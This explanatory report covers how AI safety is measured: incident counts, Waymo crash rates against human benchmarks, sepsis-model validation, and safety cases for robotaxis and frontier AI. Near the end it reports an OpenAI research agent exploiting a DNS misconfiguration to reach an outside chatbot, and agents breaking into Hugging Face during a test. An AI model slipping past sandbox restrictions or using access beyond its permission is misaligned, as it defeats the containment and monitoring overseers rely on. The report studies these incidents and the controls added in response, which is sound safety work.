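The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, had numbered its entries up to 1,697 by late September 2026. Its newest entries then included an AI scribe that added a false claim of drug use to an Australian patient's medical record, and police officers who used licence-plate readers to track women. The scribe made an error, while the licence-plate readers presumably worked as designed and the officers misused them. Because the database includes both kinds of incident, its total can't measure how often AI systems fail.

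The database can't show a trend either. One of the police cases was in the news in October 2022 but entered the database in September 2026. If volunteers catch up on old stories one month, the count for that month will rise even if AI has caused no more harm than before.

Even counts of a single problem differ by source. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault it repaired in November, while the school district had recorded 19 violations on camera by the same date. NHTSA's summary lists eight citations from the district, and Bot Mutiny couldn't establish why the figure differs. Some violations may not have led to citations, and Waymo may have attributed some to other causes.

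The number of reported violations can depend more on how closely people are watching than on how often violations happen. Suppose cameras catch 90 percent of violations in one city, and passers-by catch 10 percent in another. If the first city reports 18 violations and the second reports nine, the real numbers are about 20 and 90. In the same way, Austin's bus cameras have made its streets look worse than those of cities without them.

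Comparing failure counts also requires a denominator. School Bus Fleet notes that human drivers commit the vast majority of Austin's thousands of stop-arm violations, but this doesn't show that Waymo's cars are safer, because people drive far more miles there. A comparison would require knowing how many stopped school buses each group encountered.

A count of known failures gives a minimum, which is enough for some purposes. A single violation after the rollout showed that Waymo's fix had not removed the hazard. Other companies often learn more from the details of a failure than from totals. Any robotaxi operator that reads the NTSB's account can ask its own remote staff the same question, deliberately give the car a wrong answer in a simulation, and see whether it drives past the bus.

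## Measuring safety from results in the field

A failure rate shows whether a product is safe only when compared with what would have happened without it. This comparison works fairly well for robotaxis, because their use is measured in miles and human drivers cover the same streets. It is much harder for a hospital tool that warns of an illness, since some patients would have recovered without the warning and others would have died despite it.

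### Robotaxis against human drivers

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, covered 7.14 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles with nobody at the wheel. All the researchers worked at Waymo. The cars had 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against 2.80 for human drivers, a reduction of 80 percent. For crashes reported to police, the rates were 2.1 and 4.68, a reduction of 55 percent. (Waymo (2023) had first announced reductions of 85 and 57 percent.)

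Six of the same researchers extended the work to 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). According to Waymo's summary, injury crash rates were lower than the human benchmarks by 92 percent for pedestrians, 82 percent for cyclists and for motorcyclists, and 96 percent at intersections.

Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. Researchers from Swiss Re, a reinsurer, worked with Waymo to study liability claims over 25.3 million miles. As Jang (2026) recounts in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, they found nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury, at rates 88 and 92 percent below those for human drivers. Compared with only the newest human-driven cars, the rates were 86 and 90 percent lower, so better vehicles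 explain little of the difference.

Two injury claims, however, are too few to estimate the reduction precisely. Human drivers would have had about 25, and the true reduction could be anywhere from about 71 to 99 percent. Liability claims also depend on who seems to be at fault, so a car that other drivers often run into could still have few claims against it.

The newest figures from Waymo, released in September 2026, cover 271.3 million miles up to June:

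| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo also reports 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, which works out to about three where human drivers would have had 58. The smallest reduction was in rear-end crashes with injuries, at 48 percent.

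### How the benchmark changes the answer

Waymo's injury rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 to 0.86, while the human benchmark varies more than threefold. The reduction in each city therefore depends mostly on the human benchmark. Comparing Waymo's San Francisco rate with the Phoenix benchmark would give a reduction of 66 percent instead of 90.

Crash rates also depend on the type of road. Across the United States, about 3.3 vehicles per million miles are in a police-reported crash, compared with 4.1 for passenger vehicles on surface streets. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and gives more weight to human crash rates in the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour. People crash more often late at night, so if Waymo's cars drive late at night more than most drivers do, the benchmark is too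 low and the true reduction is larger than the comparison shows.

The US road safety regulator estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, whereas a robotaxi's sensors detect nearly every contact. Waymo therefore divides the police count of human drivers' injury crashes by 0.68, which raises the human rate by almost half. Without this correction, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would be about 74 percent instead of 82. The correction uses a national average, and reporting rates may differ between cities.

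For minor damage, the uncertainty is too great for a useful comparison. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) put the crash rate of human Uber drivers in San Francisco at 15.5 per million miles, about the same as Waymo's. Kusano and colleagues cite a study that fitted San Francisco ride-hail cars with recording equipment and found 64.9. Waymo's cars look no better than professional drivers on the first figure and far better on the second. (The comparison with Uber used only about a million driverless Waymo miles, or roughly 15 crashes.)

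Another easy mistake is to confuse the number of crashes with the number of vehicles in them. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so comparing its rate with human crashes per mile makes robotaxis look almost twice as bad as they are.

### Evidence from outside Waymo

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22 percent. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. The judgements were subjective, but counting every "maybe" as a yes raised Waymo's rate.

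They found a reduction of only 35 percent in San Francisco. They compared Waymo's cars, which drove mainly in the city, with human drivers across a wider area that includes Oakland. The human rate in that area was 2.40 police-reported crashes per million miles, while Kusano and colleagues used 5.86 for the city. With the city rate, the same Waymo crashes would give a reduction of about 73 percent, so much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of area.

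Teoh and colleagues also found that nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty. Empty cars have no occupants to injure, which lowers the injury rate even if the cars drive no better. They add that a crash rate below the human average doesn't make a robotaxi "safe", because that average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard, but nobody knows how many miles they drive.

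Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), so none of this can be repeated for other companies. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage. Jang collected reports of 2,450 incidents from every company that reports to the regulator, had a language model classify the written descriptions, and compared the 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of human crashes.

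Under every definition Jang tried, two types of crash made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. The share was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, and 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for single-vehicle crashes. In rear-end crashes, the driverless car was also far more often the one that was hit. These results fit Waymo's large reduction at intersections, but they can't show that driverless cars crash less, because one type's share also falls if other types become more common. Waymo accounts for 79 percent of the driverless incidents, so the study provides little evidence about smaller operators. The language model's crash types matched the companies' coded data only 74 percent of the time. Jang checked whether such errors could explain the results, and the finding about single-vehicle crashes is more secure than the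 one about turning crashes.

Jang also estimated how much empty cars affect this comparison. Someone was injured in 28 percent of the driverless crashes and 66 percent of the human-driven ones. In crashes where the driverless car was occupied, the share was 44 percent, so empty cars account for about 42 percent of the gap.

### What a record without deaths can show

Deaths are so rare that a fleet may have none for years. The 3/p rule for first releases also works in reverse, so after *n* miles without a death, the 95 percent upper bound on the death rate is about 3/n per mile. If the true rate were higher, the fleet would have had less than a 5 percent chance of driving that far without a death.

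Waymo's first 7.14 million miles included no fatal crash. The 95 percent upper bound on the death rate is therefore 3 ÷ 7,140,000 per mile, or about 42 deaths per 100 million miles. The US rate has recently been between 1.1 and 1.2, so the record was compatible with a death rate up to about 35 times that of human drivers. An ordinary human fleet would also have had a 92 percent chance of driving that far without a death.

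A fleet needs roughly 250 to 270 million miles without a death to bring the upper bound on its death rate down to the US rate, and twice as many to show that its rate is at most half that. The required mileage also depends on the benchmark. On the streets that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. A fleet would need about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to bring the bound down to that rate. The 50 million Waymo miles in their study had no fatal crashes, which gave an upper bound of 6 per 100 million.

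Waymo has now driven 271 million miles. However, the 3/n rule applies only if nobody has died, and Waymo's table doesn't separate deaths from serious injuries. A single death raises the bound to about 4.7/n. Waymo thinks it still has too few miles to compare deaths separately. The calculation also assumes that the risk stayed constant, although the software changed many times over those miles.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, propose making dangerous events more common in a simulation, then correcting for the increase. For example, if cars cut in 100 times as often as on real roads, each resulting crash counts as a hundredth of a crash. This greatly reduces the driving needed, provided the simulated drivers behave like real ones.

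### A good average with a repeated failure

Waymo's cars kept illegally passing stopped school buses while their overall injury rate stayed far below that of human drivers. The violations recorded in Austin caused no crashes, so they did not raise the injury rate.

Even a fault that injures people might barely change the overall crash rate. At Waymo's current rate, its cars would have 67 injury crashes in 100 million miles, compared with 377 for human drivers. If a fault near school buses caused ten more injury crashes, the reduction would drop from 82 to 80 percent. That change would be easy to miss in the total, but ten injured children would be a good reason to stop the cars.

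Averages over several years also hide differences between software versions, since a faulty release may account for only a small part of the mileage. Dividing the data into smaller groups, however, leaves little in each. Jang's insurance study used 116 million miles from four cities, but in estimating each city's risk, its model gave that city's own record a weight of only 0.12 to 0.46 and relied on the shared average for the rest. There is much less data for a single software version in one city.

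Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that a crash rate below the human average isn't enough to show that the risk is reasonable. Waymo judges whether the risk is reasonable before release, based partly on predicted collision risk, and then uses field results to check that judgment.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if they get antibiotics early. Epic, which makes medical record software used in many US hospitals, built a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from their record. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model by the time Wong, Otles and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021).

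They applied the model to 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. They measured its discrimination, meaning how often it scores a patient with sepsis above one without. Guessing would achieve 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. With alerts at a score of 6 or more, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
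| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model detected 33 percent of the sepsis cases and raised an alert for 18 percent of all stays. Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Of the 843 sepsis patients the model detected, only 183 had gone without prompt antibiotics, so about one alert in 38 could have helped doctors notice a case they were slow to treat.

The study covered one hospital system and defined sepsis differently than Epic had when developing the model. But hospitals that buy such a model need to know how it performs on their own patients, and Epic's figures were a poor guide to that in Michigan.

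Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, so the 2021 results don't describe the current product. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (2022) reported that the company had changed its definition of when sepsis begins, made the model depend less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it.

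The change concerning antibiotics addresses a basic problem in evaluating such models. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders treatment, the order goes into the record, and a model can score the patient as high-risk without giving the doctor any new information. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using about 77,000 earlier Michigan stays. The Epic model's discrimination was 0.62 when they counted scores up to when a patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they left out scores from after doctors had recognised the illness.

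### Trials with patients

How well a model ranks patients by risk doesn't show whether it helps them, because that also depends on who gets the alert and what they do about it. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration Using a Provider and Pharmacist Facing Sepsis Early Warning System* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of the original Epic model in an emergency department in Cleveland. The trial randomly assigned 598 patients to ordinary care or to care in which doctors and pharmacists saw the model's alerts. With the alerts, the typical wait for antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and patients spent on average 1.6 more days alive and out of hospital. A model that ranks patients poorly can apparently still be useful if a pharmacist is ready to act on its alerts, though this was a small trial at one hospital.

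Studies without random assignment are harder to interpret. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) followed another sepsis model, TREWS, at five hospitals. The death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but wards that respond quickly to alerts may also give better care in other ways.

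Some of the strongest evidence comes from breast cancer screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their scans either read by two radiologists, as usual, or scored by AI, which sent most of them to a single radiologist. Using AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) then counted the cancers found between screenings, which include those the screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial rules out a large increase in missed cancers.

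*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits to clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had a language model that checked their decisions. OpenAI and the clinics' operator ran the study jointly. Doctors who reviewed the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit, with 3.8 percent saying they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent without the tool. A trial would have to follow up about 24,000 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that small.

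## Safety cases, standards and outside review

Before a product's first release, there are no field results, so someone has to judge whether the company's tests, hazard analyses and reasoning are enough to justify releasing it. Engineers in several industries set out this reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) follows UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, in limiting each case to a particular use in a particular environment. Industries often adopted safety cases after a disaster. Britain, for example, began to require them for offshore oil platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988.

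### Claims, evidence, arguments and defeaters

A claim is a statement about safety that could turn out to be false. Evidence is what the company has measured or observed, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A defeater is a reason to doubt any of these. For the detector in the pedestrian emergency brake, a small part of the case might look like this, with invented test results:

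| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | On rural roads in clear daylight, the detector misses at most 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres |
| Evidence | In a test it missed 300 of 5,000 pedestrians, or 6 percent, with a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points |
| Argument | The pedestrians in the test resemble those the car will meet, and the developers did not train on the test images, so the miss rate on the road should be similar |
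| Defeater | Nobody in the test images was pushing a bicycle |

The missing bicycles could make the claim false. If 3 percent of real pedestrians push a bicycle and the detector misses half of them, the overall miss rate is about 7.3 percent (0.97 × 6 + 0.03 × 50). The test result would still be correct, but the argument that it applies to real roads would fail. Other defeaters cast doubt on the evidence, such as wrongly labelled images, or contradict the claim directly, as when a test car fails to brake.

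The company can't keep people with bicycles off rural roads, so it has to test the detector on them and probably retrain it. It should also keep the defeater in the safety case, along with the answer to it. If a safety case contains no defeaters, a reader can't tell whether the team answered every doubt or never looked for any.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS; Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work of assuring a learned component into six stages and provides a template argument for each, drawn as a diagram of linked claims and evidence. Following the method completely produces 34 items of evidence. Borg and colleagues used it for their simulated brake.

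The team first describes the car, the roads and the detector's role. It then sets requirements for the detector without mentioning machine learning. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a component must correctly locate pedestrians on or near a crossing when the car is 50 metres away. If a radar or a driver can catch some of the detector's mistakes, the team can set less strict requirements, though it should allow for drivers who trust the automation too much. The rest of the case assumes that these requirements are correct, and the company has to defend that assumption in a separate safety case for the whole car.

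In the second stage, the team turns the job description into requirements it can measure on a model. The box a detector draws around a pedestrian might have to be at most 10 percent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. The 7 percent limit on misses is another requirement. The team also has to show that these limits are strict enough, perhaps by simulating whether a car whose detector barely meets them would stop in time.

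The third stage concerns data. The team lists what the images must include, collects separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification, and checks each set against the list. During this check, the team might notice that the bicycles were missing, provided that "pushing a bicycle" was on the list.

The team then trains the model, tests it on the internal set and improves it until it meets the requirements. The team also records why it chose this kind of model.

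In the fifth stage, verification, the team tests the model on the images the developers haven't seen. This matters because developers try many models, and the one that does best on a given set of images may do so partly by luck. Suppose they made 50 models, each with a true miss rate of 7.5 percent of pedestrians. If they tested all 50 on the same 5,000 pedestrians and the models' errors were independent, the best would appear to miss about 6.7 percent and seem to pass. In practice the models would make many of the same mistakes, so the effect would be smaller, but the chosen model's result would still tend to look better than its true performance.

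Finally, engineers install the model in the car and test it there. The camera or processor may differ from the one used in development, and other components can add errors. For example, the image check may wrongly reject a pedestrian.

A failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. Hawkins and colleagues allow a team to reconsider the requirements if the model can't meet them. This is sometimes reasonable, because the original limit may have been stricter than the hazard justified. But a team that wants to raise the limit from 7 percent to 8 should have to show again that the car would be safe enough, since the model's failure to meet the old limit is no evidence that the new one is acceptable.

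Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for models that engineers train on labelled examples before release. It is harder to use for a chatbot built on another company's model, because only that company can document the training data and process.

### Absence of unreasonable risk

Waymo applies the same kind of reasoning to a whole robotaxi service. Its safety case mainly claims "absence of unreasonable risk". ISO 26262, the car standard for malfunctions, defines a risk as unreasonable if society's moral standards make it unacceptable in the circumstances. American law also defines vehicle safety in terms of unreasonable risk. Neither definition gives a number, so Waymo has to decide for each release which risks are unreasonable.

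Nine of its staff describe how in a paper that Waymo offers as a model for the industry. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve criteria:

| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether analysts have examined the hazards of the car, its driving and the service, and whether engineers have reduced every risk above its target |
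| Cybersecurity | How easily someone could attack the service, and how bad the results would be |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes a test for each requirement, and how risky the remaining ones are |
| Collision avoidance testing | How the car handles conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers and earlier releases |
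| Impeded progress | How often the car stops improperly, drives too slowly or gets stranded |
| Rules of the road | How well the car obeys traffic law in tests and in use |
| Vulnerable road users | How the car behaves near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | How the car does in situations likely to cause serious injury, and how often staff still discover new ones |
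| Conservative severity estimates | The worst that each known bug could plausibly do, and whether someone has dealt with it |
| Risk management | Whether staff have reviewed each remaining risk above "very low", and resolved it on time |
| Field safety | Whether Waymo can find new dangers on the road and respond, if necessary by suspending the service |

The reference driver for collision avoidance can be a computer model of a sober person watching the conflict develop. This is a harder standard to meet than the average human driver, but it covers only conflicts that someone else starts.

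A company needs criteria that measure driving and criteria that measure whether staff have finished their work, because a car can do well in every test its engineers thought of and still have a hazard that nobody analysed. But finished paperwork is weak evidence if the analysts overlooked something.

Waymo also wants evidence about both average performance and particular situations. Its predicted crash rate would not have exposed the fault that made its cars pass stopped school buses, since no crash resulted. The traffic-law criterion could have exposed it if the tests included a school bus encounter that triggered the fault. Outsiders can't tell whether the tests omitted such an encounter or the result fell within Waymo's target.

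They can't tell, partly because the paper contains no targets. Waymo sets its targets before each review and has described elsewhere how it chooses some of them. It argues that companies and regulators must agree on what to measure before they can agree on minimum values. That is a fair point about industry standards, but it doesn't explain why Waymo couldn't publish its own targets in the meantime.

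Waymo's managers weigh all twelve criteria together, and none is a formal gate that a release must pass regardless of the other results. In practice, a single event has been enough to block a deployment, and enough for Waymo to restrict a service that was already running. The flexibility is useful in some ways, because the criteria are at different stages of development and Waymo often tries out a new one before giving it formal weight. But it also lets managers who want a release put less weight on a bad result. A published minimum for the worst hazards would limit this and still leave room for judgement about the rest.

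### Who approves a release, and how far it may drive

At Waymo, a specialist is responsible for each criterion. The specialist runs the tests or analyses, recommends targets and writes a report on the new release. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and recommends whether to approve the release. The Safety Board approves the targets, makes the final decision on the release and is accountable for that decision.

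Approval usually comes with conditions. The board can exclude a new capability, such as driving in denser fog, or have the release introduced gradually across the fleet. It can also cap the total mileage and decide how much of it each city gets. The expected amount of harm depends on the mileage as well as on the car:

expected injury crashes = injury crashes per mile × miles driven

Suppose Waymo predicts 0.7 injury crashes per million miles but thinks the true rate could be as high as 3. With a cap of 500,000 miles, it should expect at most 1.5 injury crashes. At the higher rate, a fleet that drove 10 million miles before anyone reconsidered would have about 30.

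A low cap also limits what the company learns. The fleet would have about a 70 percent chance of driving 500,000 miles without an injury crash at the predicted rate, and about a 22 percent chance at the pessimistic rate. A clean record would therefore favour the predicted rate by about three to one, which is useful but far from conclusive. Before raising the cap, the board needs other evidence, such as near misses and simulations of how they might have ended.

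### Waymo's judgement and Zoox's number

Waymo doesn't add up the risks under its twelve criteria, because it thinks nobody can yet combine such different sources of harm into one reliable figure. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, does combine them, and explains how in *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (CleanTechnica, 2026). It estimates how many miles its service would drive per collision, per injury and per death. Each estimate covers the driving software, the vehicle and the operations, including mistakes by remote staff. Before any change that affects safety goes live, Zoox updates the estimates, and the total must meet its targets.

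Engineers combine the estimates by adding the rates of harm. Suppose the driving software causes 0.5 injuries per million miles, operations cause 0.1 and vehicle faults cause 0.05. The total is 0.65, or one injury per 1.5 million miles. If the company has underestimated the risk from operations by a factor of ten, the true total is 1.55, or one injury per 645,000 miles. Operations, which are poorly understood, would then cause twice as many injuries as the driving software, which engineers have studied closely.

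The sum is still useful because managers can see which risk contributes most, and they can't approve a release that misses the target without openly changing a number. But some risks have no record from which to estimate a rate. For example, any figure for an attack that took control of every car at once would be close to a guess. Waymo's caution seems justified for risks like this.

The two approaches overlap. Waymo, like Zoox, predicts crash rates and compares them with those of human drivers. Zoox accepts that very rare situations can barely affect its total, so it tests them separately and requires its car to do at least as well as an ordinary human driver in simulation. Zoox also tracks near misses and compliance with traffic law. The larger difference is that Zoox must meet its numerical target before release, while Waymo's board may weigh one result against another. Zoox describes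 the target as "significantly safer" than human driving without saying by how much, so outsiders can't check its decision any more than they can check Waymo's.

### What the standards require

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, a plain summary of the company's criteria, says that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a self-driving car is ready. Four documents address much of this question, but none specifies how much risk is acceptable.

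| Document | Status | What a company must do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second edition, 2018 | Find hazards caused by malfunctions, rate them, and use stricter methods for the worse ones | Harm when nothing malfunctions, and how to specify a learned model |
| ISO 21448 | First edition, 2022 | Look for situations in which a system harms someone while working as designed, and set acceptance criteria | The values of the criteria, and how many unknown hazards may remain |
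| ISO/PAS 8800 | First edition, 2024 | Set safety requirements for AI components, manage their data and build an argument that they are safe | Which measures and thresholds to use |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | Write a safety case that covers a long list of topics, have it independently assessed, and monitor whether its claims hold | The design, the tests and the acceptable level of risk |

ISO 26262 is most precise about hardware. Engineers rate a hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and whether a driver could control it. For the worst rating, dangerous random hardware failures should occur fewer than ten times per billion hours. The standard has no equivalent limit for a learned detector's mistakes, and a detector that misses 6 percent of pedestrians could never meet such a limit by itself.

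ISO 21448 deals more directly with mistakes that happen without any malfunction, such as a detector missing a pedestrian. A company must choose its own acceptance criterion and a target that would show it has met that criterion. For example, the criterion might be fewer injuries than human drivers cause, and the target might be a certain number of test miles without an injury.

ISO/PAS 8800 is the only one of the four written specifically for AI in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard but must replace or withdraw after at most six years. UL 4600 is closest to Waymo's approach because its central requirement is a safety case. Under UL 4600, the assessor must be independent of the people who wrote the case but may work for the same company.

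American law doesn't require robotaxi companies to follow any of these documents. Zoox applies ISO 26262 to the vehicle itself, where the standard fits best, and relies on simulation and road tests for the driving software.

### Confirmation bias and unknown hazards

People who set out to show that their product is safe may stop looking for problems once they have a convincing argument. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has long warned that safety cases encourage this. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. It had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an official review, found that the people who wrote the safety case had missed the danger partly because most people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, after 30 years of flying.

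Waymo's main answer to this objection is to have the safety case written by people who didn't build or run the methods it describes. Certified safety experts lead the writing team. The methods' owners check the description for errors, and a third internal reviewer looks for bias. Someone who didn't design a test is probably more willing to ask what it leaves out. Still, all these people work for Waymo, and the writers depend on the owners to tell them about weaknesses that aren't written down.

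In 2023, Waymo published its approach to building a safety case, but not the case itself, partly to counter the suspicion that companies build their cases around favourable results after seeing them. Publishing the method first makes it harder to change quietly. Waymo's targets would also be harder to change quietly if it published them.

A company could go further and pay some staff to try to refute its safety case. Leveson wants engineers to try to show that a system is unsafe, and a team would have an incentive to do that if it earned credit for each serious flaw it found in the case. The company would also have to protect those staff from managers who wanted to release the product.

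Unknown hazards are harder to address because nobody can write a test for a danger nobody has imagined. Waymo tracks how often its staff discover new kinds of high-risk situation. A method devised by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good uses such counts to give a rough estimate of how likely the next case is to be of a new type. If engineers have sorted 1,000 near misses by type, and 20 of the types have occurred only once, that chance is about 20 in 1,000, or 2 percent. The estimate holds only while conditions stay the same, so a new city or a major software release could make it too low.

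Mileage caps and field monitoring can also limit how many people encounter a hazard before the company reacts, although they can't reveal it before someone encounters it. A safety case is therefore more believable if the company admits that it has missed something and shows how it would find out.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, adopted safety cases later than carmakers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that companies write and share them, and that governments consider using them to check compliance with any future rules. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), by Feakins, Habli and Morgan, re-examines safety cases for frontier AI from the viewpoint of established safety engineering. Habli also helped to write AMLAS. This paper too ties a safety case to a given context, which is hard to define for a general-purpose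 model.

OpenAI now wants to apply the idea before deployment too. Its agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a safety case that covered only released products would have missed the danger. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability makes models more complex in unexpected ways.

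In November, OpenAI described the safeguards that such arguments would rest on. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a summary of the document in 日本時事新聞, lists four kinds of protection: training the model to behave as intended, restricting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring it. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on restrictions and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust training alone to prevent harm. Once staff use a model for real work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so its own behaviour matters much more.

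An incident on 20 September 2026 shows how a claim in a safety case can fail. OpenAI's research environment was supposed to keep models off the internet. An agent working on a search task found a mistake in the environment's settings for DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the work.

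The monitoring worked when the restriction failed, which is why OpenAI uses several protections. But most of the delay came after a person knew about the problem. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. Its systems now halt a job automatically when they detect that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. These repairs address the failure well because they don't depend on someone making a quick decision.

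OpenAI says it will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence isn't good enough. An internal advisory group can review decisions at each stage, and a board committee oversees the process. As at Waymo, the people who decide what is good enough work for the company or sit on its board.

### Outside auditors

When a company writes, reviews and approves its own safety case, outsiders have to trust its judgement. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord that includes independent audits. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would continue to let the largest AI developers regulate themselves.

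Each company has agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure that models don't access computer systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

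Financial auditors check a company's accounts against rules written by someone else. The AI companies write their own standards, and they don't have to hire auditors until a month before those standards must be in place. An auditor could confirm that a company follows its own rules without judging whether they are strict enough.

It is also unclear who is qualified to do the work. Desai (2026) says in *Schellman CEO* that the accord has a large loophole, and asks who will audit the auditors. The question is a good one, although Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules about who may provide it. OpenAI supports a California bill that would set standards for AI auditors, and another on independent safety assessments. Even a qualified auditor may struggle, because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them (Krywko, *Can independent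 AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*).

Anthropic has begun to give a team from METR access similar to that of its own employees, and METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic won't publish information it considers dangerous or commercially sensitive, which has been a persistent problem for outsiders, and this access should help. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets some conditions for evaluators, who should know how tests of advanced models can go wrong, own no shares in the company, and not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) examines whether the METR arrangement will create meaningful oversight.

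In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and choose its own priorities within it. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares that work to contracting. Mowshowitz argues that the agreements as a whole fall short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees, but welcomes them because OpenAI acted voluntarily and the organisations are credible.

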